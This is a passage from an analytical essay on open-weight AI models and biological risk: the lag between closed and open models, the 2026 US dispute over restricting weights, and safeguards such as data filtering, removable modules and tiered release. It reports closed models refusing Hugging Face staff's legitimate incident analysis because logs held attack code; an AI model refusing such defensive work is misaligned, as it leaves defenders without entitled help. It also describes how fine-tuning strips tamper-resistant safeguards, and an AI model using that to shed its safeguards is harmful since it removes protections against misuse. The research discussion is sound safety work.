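Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* takes the sceptical view further. A week after the release, its columnist called K3 "kind of 'meh'" and argued that Chinese open models follow a pattern of impressive benchmarks and disappointing performance. He thought they did not yet appear capable of much damage, though they could become so. His point about hacking agrees with the government tests. He offers no measurements for biology, and even if K3 is mediocre by the standards of July 2026, it could still be better than GPT-5 and have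 passed a level that closed models reached a year before.

### How long open models take to catch up

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open one matching it. To measure it, testers need to put the models on one scale. CAISI does this with item response theory, a statistical method that uses results from many benchmarks to estimate how difficult each task is and how able each model is. On its scale, a lead of d points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400), so a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, a model 100 points ahead solves about 64% of them, and a model 400 points ahead solves about 91%.

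The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the open model matching it. Three estimates are available for 2025 and 2026.

- Overall capability. CAISI's match between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 implies a lag of about six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, as reported by Zhang, was six months to a year, and the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* repeated it.
- Hacking. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.
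- Ordinary biology research. LatchBio's comparison of Kimi K3 with Opus 4.6 implies about five months, although one company's tests of one model are a weak basis for a general figure.

None of these is an estimate of the lag in biological skills that matter for weapons. Epoch AI's and CAISI's figures combine many subjects, which can hide large differences between them. For example, there was no measurable gap between GLM-5.2 (91.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) on a set of very hard science questions that includes biology. But on a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

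The science questions may understate the gap, because every leading model now scores close to the maximum. But if knowledge spreads to open models faster than the ability to do long projects, open models could have almost no lag on written biology questions and a lag of more than six months on complicated design work. That difference affects who benefits, because an expert may need only the knowledge, while a novice also needs a model that can keep a long project on track.

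SecureBio's tests give a better idea of how fast closed frontier models have improved in biology itself. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 52.0% | 10.6 |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 64.7% | 11.0 |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 56.2% | 8.2 |
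| World-class biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 5.6 |

The settings of the two rounds were not identical, so the differences are approximate, but they still show that by spring 2026 the level that triggered OpenAI's safeguards was no longer near the frontier. An open model would have passed gpt-5-thinking in biology by April 2026 only if it was less than eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's range for the lag is six months to a year, which leaves open whether one had. By August 2026, the best open model would have matched GPT-5 even if it was a full year behind. So if biology roughly follows general capability, open models reached the level that first triggered safeguards between early 2026 and August.

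Release dates can also understate the lag. Closed developers sometimes keep a finished model for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with some of the models METR examined in autumn 2026. If a company held a model for three months and an open rival matched it six months after release, the rival would be nine months behind. The release date matters more for biological misuse, because the public cannot misuse a model that only its developer has, but the date when the developer first had the model matters more for the balance of power between companies.

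### A timing example

A simple calculation shows how restraint at the biological line affects what the public can download by the time models matter for power. Suppose the closed frontier reaches the line in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and a power-relevant level in May 2026, within the quarter the economic evidence favours. With capability measured in months of progress at the closed frontier, the line is at 0 and the power-relevant level is at 12.

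An open developer that is L months behind and ignores the line has a model at level t − L after t months. A developer that respects the line publishes nothing above 0. The open frontier is the level of the best model that anyone has published.

The next table shows the result for May 2026 with the leading open developer at each end of Epoch AI's range, assuming the second-best open developer is three months behind the leader. These results are calculated from the assumptions, not measured.

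| Open developers that stop at the line | Open frontier with a six-month lag | Open frontier with a twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| All except the leader | 6 | 0 |
| Only the leader | 3 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

If the lag is twelve months, the best open model only reached the threshold in May 2026, so restraint has had no effect yet. If the lag is six months, restraint has mattered since November 2025, and its effect depends on which developers hold back. If every developer except the leader stops releasing models above the threshold, the public has the same best open model as if nobody had stopped. If only the leader stops, the best open model is three months further behind, because that is the gap between the leader and the next developer that ignores the threshold. Open models stay below the threshold only if every developer stops.

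The outcome therefore depends on the most capable developer that does not respect the line. An unrestrained developer far behind the others has no effect until it reaches the line. In 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot had the best open models and gave no sign of stopping for biological reasons, so events were close to the first two rows. Even if OpenAI had refused to publish a successor to gpt-oss, the public would still have had GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

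On these assumptions, open models are not power-relevant in May 2026, even without any restraint. With a six-month lag, they reach level 12 in November 2026. If the leader stops, the next developer reaches it in February 2027. With a twelve-month lag and no restraint, open models reach it in May 2027. By then closed frontier models are more capable, so holding an open model at level 12 may no longer change a company's standing, although it would have in 2026.

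The figures depend on the starting date. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 leaves only nine months until May 2026. Assuming no restraint, the open frontier in May 2026 would be three months past the level that triggered safeguards if the lag is six months, and three months short of it if the lag is twelve.

The example also assumes a constant lag, but the lag may change. The White House claimed that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, that is, by training K3 on Fable's answers, though Semafor notes that some experts doubt this. If open developers do depend on closed models in this way, closed developers could lengthen the lag by guarding their outputs better. Using a single scale is also a simplification, because a developer that could remove dangerous biology from a model without weakening the rest could respect the line and still publish a model at level 6 in everything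 else.

Without such a method, the public falls further and further behind the closed developers if every open developer stops at the threshold. The gap is twelve months in May 2026 and grows by a month every month after that, as long as the closed frontier keeps its pace and the threshold stays where it is. If no open developer stops, the gap stays at six months.

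## The 2026 dispute over withholding weights, and ways to avoid the choice

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a dispute in the United States over whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Biological weapons were only one of the issues, along with hacking, competition with China and the profits of closed developers. But both sides had to explain what the public gains or loses when a developer withholds a model's weights, a question the companies' biological thresholds do not cover.

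### The proposed curbs

Around 20 July, reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Officials publicly complained about distillation, not biology. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that do this. China denied that its developers had used distillation unfairly, and warned on 27 July that it would answer any penalties with its own.

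### The industry's case for open weights

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August the updated list in Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories.

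Much of their case is economic. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. When many companies can adapt and sell the same model, they compete on cloud services, chips and applications as well as on the model, which lowers prices and spreads the gains. Customers who hold the weights can also keep their data in-house, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier.

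The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after publication and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed one may be breached or fail without anyone outside noticing. If society relies on a few closed models, they say, each becomes a single point of failure. They want the government to give smaller developers more access to computing and to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted laws that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

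An incident that month supports the point about defenders. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, using AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Nobody compared the models under the same conditions, and Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model in reserve.

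The signatories do not mention biology, where their argument about defenders is much weaker. A security team with a good model can find a flaw in its software and repair it within days, but a hospital with the same model still has to wait for a vaccine.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

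Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

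His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

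He supports three other measures:

- Chips. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. This would slow the training of any Chinese model, secret or public.
- Distillation. The government should deter industrial-scale copying of American models, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier.
- Testing. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

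Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that they could help attackers more. A sufficiently capable model might let attackers quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence takes years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

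This is his best argument against open release, because giving everyone the model does little to speed up clinical trials or vaccine production. But it assumes that models can give attackers that much help, and the laboratory trial with novices found at most modest gains from the models of mid-2025. Amodei wants testing before release to settle the matter. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but the answer also depends on how quickly a country can respond to an outbreak, which the tests cannot measure.

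A testing requirement also needs a rule for models that fail. A closed model with dangerous biological abilities might pass because of its classifiers and monitoring, which an open model with the same abilities cannot have. Mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on open models above the biological threshold, even though Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category. He thinks new training methods might make open models safer, which could allow them to pass.

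### Who profits from each position

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate competing start-ups and open models. Amodei agreed that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban is some evidence that he meant this, because Anthropic stood to gain from one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

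The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI and Google signed even though they depend on selling closed models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights.

Commey assumes that a company chooses the release policy that maximises π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the expected harm to society and χ is the share of that harm the company bears. If χ is small, a company that profits from controlled access may withhold too much, and one that profits from wide adoption may publish too much. What a company earns from its position therefore does not show which policy is better for society. Judging that requires evidence about J, preferably from someone who profits from neither policy, which is a good reason to support outside testing regardless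 of who proposes it.

Several officials and executives already favoured some form of testing. Shepard and Eastland report that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had called for mandatory tests of the most advanced models. Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar.

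In late September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In November, Z.ai endorsed a lower misuse threshold for open models, which put it closer to Amodei than to the letter's signatories on biological risk.

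### Hosted access spreads use but not control

A developer that withholds a model's weights because of its virology capabilities also withholds its ability to write software, draft contracts and speed up research. If those abilities become valuable enough to change the standing of companies or states, a rule meant to prevent weapons will also determine who controls those abilities.

The main objection to this argument is that developers sell access to closed models. Anthropic had thousands of large customers by September 2026, and none of them needed the weights. Renting may even suit most customers better. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators to run K3, which few small organisations could afford. So withholding weights over biological risk does not deny everyone else the economic use of a model, though the developer still sets the price and the rules and decides who can be a customer.

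Governments can also use that control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam describes. The export controls were brief, but customers could not keep the models running in the meantime. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the directive, and no government can switch off the copies people downloaded.

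Open weights do not give everyone equal control either, because someone still has to own the hardware. But several companies can host the same open model, so a customer who loses one supplier can keep using the model through another, while a customer who loses access to a closed model has to switch to a different model.

How much biological limits concentrate control depends on how many closed developers are competitive. In 2026 several had models of similar quality, so the limits helped keep control within a small group of companies rather than giving it to one. If one company pulled far ahead, the same limits would keep everyone else from having the model that gave it the lead. Amodei's statement is about the power of authoritarian states and barely addresses this possibility. The signatories raise it but offer no answer to the biological risk.

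### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Closed developers often argue that withholding weights gains time. Commey asks whose access it delays, and distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, from the many independent organisations that defend against them. If a developer withholds a model, an adversary may steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, while a small defender often has none of these options.

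In Commey's model each group finds an adequate substitute after a random wait. The rate λ describes how fast this happens, and the average wait is 1/λ years. His illustrative values are λ = 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. He then adds up each group's expected time with the capability, counting later years for less:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

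Here ρ is the discount rate, which he sets at 0.35. At that rate, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. His main result is that withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster.

This does not mean the developer should publish. Release also helps opportunistic attackers, who are unlikely to find a substitute and mostly use what is freely available. If a model gives every group the same benefit q, a group's expected capability at time t is q × e^(−λt) higher with release than with withholding. After one year, with q = 1 and Commey's values, release adds 0.39 for adversaries, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers. If adversaries are slow to find a substitute (λ = 0.2) and defenders are quick (λ = 1.5), release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after one year.

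The lower biological threshold is about novices, who resemble Commey's opportunistic attackers. The argument that withholding weights mainly delays defenders therefore fits hacking by states better than the danger developers wrote that threshold to address. The exception is when an equally capable open model is already available, because novices then have a substitute too.

Commey also derives how quickly adversaries must find substitutes for release to be the better policy. Let θ be the net harm of release when adversaries have no other route to the capability, divided by the harm they would do if they had it from the start. If θ is between 0 and 1, release is better once λ, the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ), where ρ is the discount rate. With an invented θ of 0.7 and Commey's value for ρ, that threshold is 0.82 a year, or an average wait of about 15 months.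 If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is severe, release is never better, however fast adversaries find substitutes.

A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at rate μ and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

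μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline (μ = 2.5), protection takes about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If protection takes two years on average, which is closer to Amodei's picture of biological defence, a one-year head start succeeds 26% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only 34% of the time.

The full model adds the benefits of wider access, the deterrent effect of removable safeguards and the welfare loss from irreversible harm. Commey compares the welfare of four policies at his baseline values and across 2,048 other combinations of values. A less negative welfare score is better.

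| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations where it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the range of values Commey allows, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access does best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Its share is 38.2% in the quarter of combinations with the most opportunistic misuse and 2.5% in the quarter with the least. Commey did not estimate the values from data, and most of his real-world examples concern hacking. The model is more useful for showing what a developer should measure before claiming that withholding weights gains time than for choosing a policy in biology.

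### Leaving biology out of the training data

A developer could avoid the choice if it could publish a model that was strong in general but lacked dangerous knowledge of biology. The simplest way to try this is to remove the relevant documents from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training set. In another, for the last stage of training, they used a second classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and put them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

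The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Because a model could score 46% by choosing the longest answer, they dropped questions whose answers models could guess and ran a version without visible options. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on that version, and the researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

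That is the best published evidence that an open model can keep a biological safeguard, but filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. A model with web search could therefore look up much of what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search for it too. But ChatGPT agent's main advantage over o3 was finding and combining sources, and filtering the training data would not remove that skill.

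The resistance to retraining is also modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good training data to be the real obstacle. The public dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That would deter a novice, but not an attacker with a budget of millions, which is what OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. The experiment also used small, text-only models and measured factual knowledge, so it does not show whether filtering a frontier model's training data would stop it from helping a novice in practice.

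OpenAI had a less encouraging result in the same month. It had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which performed similarly on general tests but whose biology data had not been halved. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

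The two findings are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost completely, while OpenAI left half of the material in the datasets it cut, and many facts probably appear in both halves. The comparison with o4-mini was also uncontrolled, because the models differed in other ways. A developer that wants to publish weights would probably achieve very little by halving the data. It would have to remove nearly everything on the subject, at a greater risk of losing useful biology.

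Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce that loss by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. As a harmless stand-in, they removed medicine while trying to keep the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was only about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is a hopeful sign for larger models, although frontier models are hundreds of times bigger than the largest one they tested.

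### Putting biology in a removable part

A developer that uses filtering to remove virology from a model cannot sell that model to vaccine researchers, and training a second model with the subject left in is expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both versions from one training run. Amodei cited this work, by the company AE Studio and Anthropic, in his statement.

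One method adds small modules to the model's large shared core, one for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Each layer's output is the sum of its active parts, m₁E₁ + m₂E₂ + …, where E₁ is the core, the other E terms are modules, and m is 1 for an active part and 0 for an inactive one. The developer can serve the complete model to approved customers and delete the virology module before publishing the rest.

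Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and resisted limited retraining about equally well. One training run replaced the five needed to produce separate filtered models. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the model with modules deleted did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, compared with 85% for a filtered model.

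These figures measure how well a model predicts text, not what it can help someone do. Nobody has shown that the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or that it works in models of frontier size. Some subjects may also be too closely related to separate, since the knowledge behind vaccines overlaps with that behind biological weapons. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) pursues a similar idea for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their specialised parts for each piece of text.

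If removable modules worked at full scale, they would weaken the link between biological limits and power more than any of the other methods. The public could hold the weights of a model as good as the closed one at software, law and most research. The developer would keep exclusive control only of the model's abilities in sensitive subjects, which are worth far less than its other abilities.

### Safeguards added after training

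Tamper-resistant training would be easier to adopt because it works on a finished model. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking complements filtering because it made their models worse at using dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

Attackers have consistently undone tamper-resistant training methods within several hundred steps of retraining, and often within a few dozen. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, even further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly removed circuit breaking, so a user could remove the safeguard by accident. These methods mostly hide knowledge that is still in the weights, so retraining can recover it quickly. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with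 relevant documents. Tamper-resistant training may discourage casual misuse, but so far it gives a developer little basis for publishing a model above the biological threshold.

### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Under this tiered system, a developer might publish a weak model in full but restrict or withhold a stronger one if there are credible threats of misuse.

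Developers have released models in stages before. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the weights of the largest version 264 days later, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in 2026. Delays like these let a developer stop if early users find a serious problem, but they are too short to prepare a biological defence, and the final stage still cannot be undone.

A more basic weakness, according to Özcan and colleagues, is that developers share no standard for assigning models to tiers. One company may judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes an equivalent after little testing. Licence terms cannot make up for the missing standard, because developers have trouble enforcing them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. Tiers would therefore need either a common rule or agreement among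 the leading open developers.

### Checks on DNA orders

Controls on DNA synthesis do not depend on what any developer publishes. Suppliers that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. In the model of an attack as a chain of stages, this screening lowers the chance of success at one stage for every attacker who needs to order DNA, whichever AI model they use. If screening halves that chance, it offsets an AI model that doubles the chance of success at another stage.

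SecureBio's tests suggest that DNA screening was still somewhat effective in 2025, although gpt-5-thinking scored somewhat higher than o3 at evading it. Screening also fails if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen, and it doesn't protect against weapons that require no made-to-order DNA. It could still make an open release safer.
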